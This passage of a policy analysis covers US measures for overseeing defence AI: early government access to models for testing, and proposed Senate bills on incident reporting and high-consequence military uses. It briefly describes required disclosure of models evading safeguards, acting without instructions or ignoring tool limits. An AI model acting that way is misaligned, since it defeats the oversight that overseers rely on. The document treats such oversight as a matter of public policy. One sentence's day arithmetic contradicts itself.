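Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates this kind of arrangement for a different purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the request applies to models that show advanced cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark.

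The 30 days before release and the 30 days after it total 60, three fewer than the 45-day review needs. The trusted partners may get the model before the public does, which could make up the difference. But the early tests measure what a model could do in a cyberattack or in defending against one, and the order does not entitle a military headquarters to use the time for its own tests. The Pentagon could ask for that right in its contracts.

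The order gave agencies until August 1 to develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary arrangements. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. The Congressional Research Service warned that some developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may hesitate to volunteer a model if they think testing could lead to a similar suspension, though the government may be most interested in those models.

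The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. Because the government funds them, they would be more independent of the developers than of the government, which buys the models. One of the centres belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Hegseth ended the institute's support for the operational test office in 2025.

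A proposed law would make early access compulsory. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to supply the model and the software needed to run it. NSA testers could then examine a fixed copy without relying on a service that the developer controls. The bill would not require developers to delay public release until the tests ended, and the Pentagon would still have to decide whether to wait for the results.

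### What developers would have to report

Developers know about many problems before their customers do. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to give the Pentagon some of that knowledge through the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

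| Time limit | Duty | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | The defence secretary issues the detailed rules | When the bill becomes law |
| 72 hours | A company reports a national security incident, such as the theft of a model | When it discovers the incident |
| 7 days | A company reports a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model | When it discovers that the problem is material |
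| 90 days | A company certifies that its earlier information is still accurate and complete | Repeats at least this often |

Companies would also describe their security measures, who can access their models' inner workings, and past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without instructions. Reviewers could use this information to choose their tests. For example, if a developer reported that its model sometimes ignored limits on which tools it could use, the headquarters could test for that before the next update.

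The seven-day rule depends heavily on the company's candour. The seven days start only when the company finds that a problem is material, so a slow internal investigation would delay the report without breaking the limit. Regular certification makes a knowingly false answer riskier, but it cannot reveal a fault that the company has not looked for. Companies may also fear that the Pentagon will use an honest report against them, as Michael used Anthropic's question about a military operation. A rule against using prompt reports this way would encourage openness.

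The bill would miss some problems even if every company were honest. A model's tendency to misread fuel reports might not count as a material vulnerability. A small software company that builds an assistant on another developer's model could fall below the $100 million threshold, although the model's developer might be above it.

Banks and Gillibrand had proposed the bill in the Senate by October 8, 2026, and no later action was known by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a weaker alternative, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for a House defence bill. It would give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats and require no reports from them. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

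Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on June 2, and the U.S. Senate sent it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would require realistic testing, legal review and continuous monitoring for high-consequence uses such as targeting support. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve such uses in writing.

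The department would also have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because this requirement covers first deployments, the department might not have to notify Congress again if it replaced the model inside an approved targeting system.
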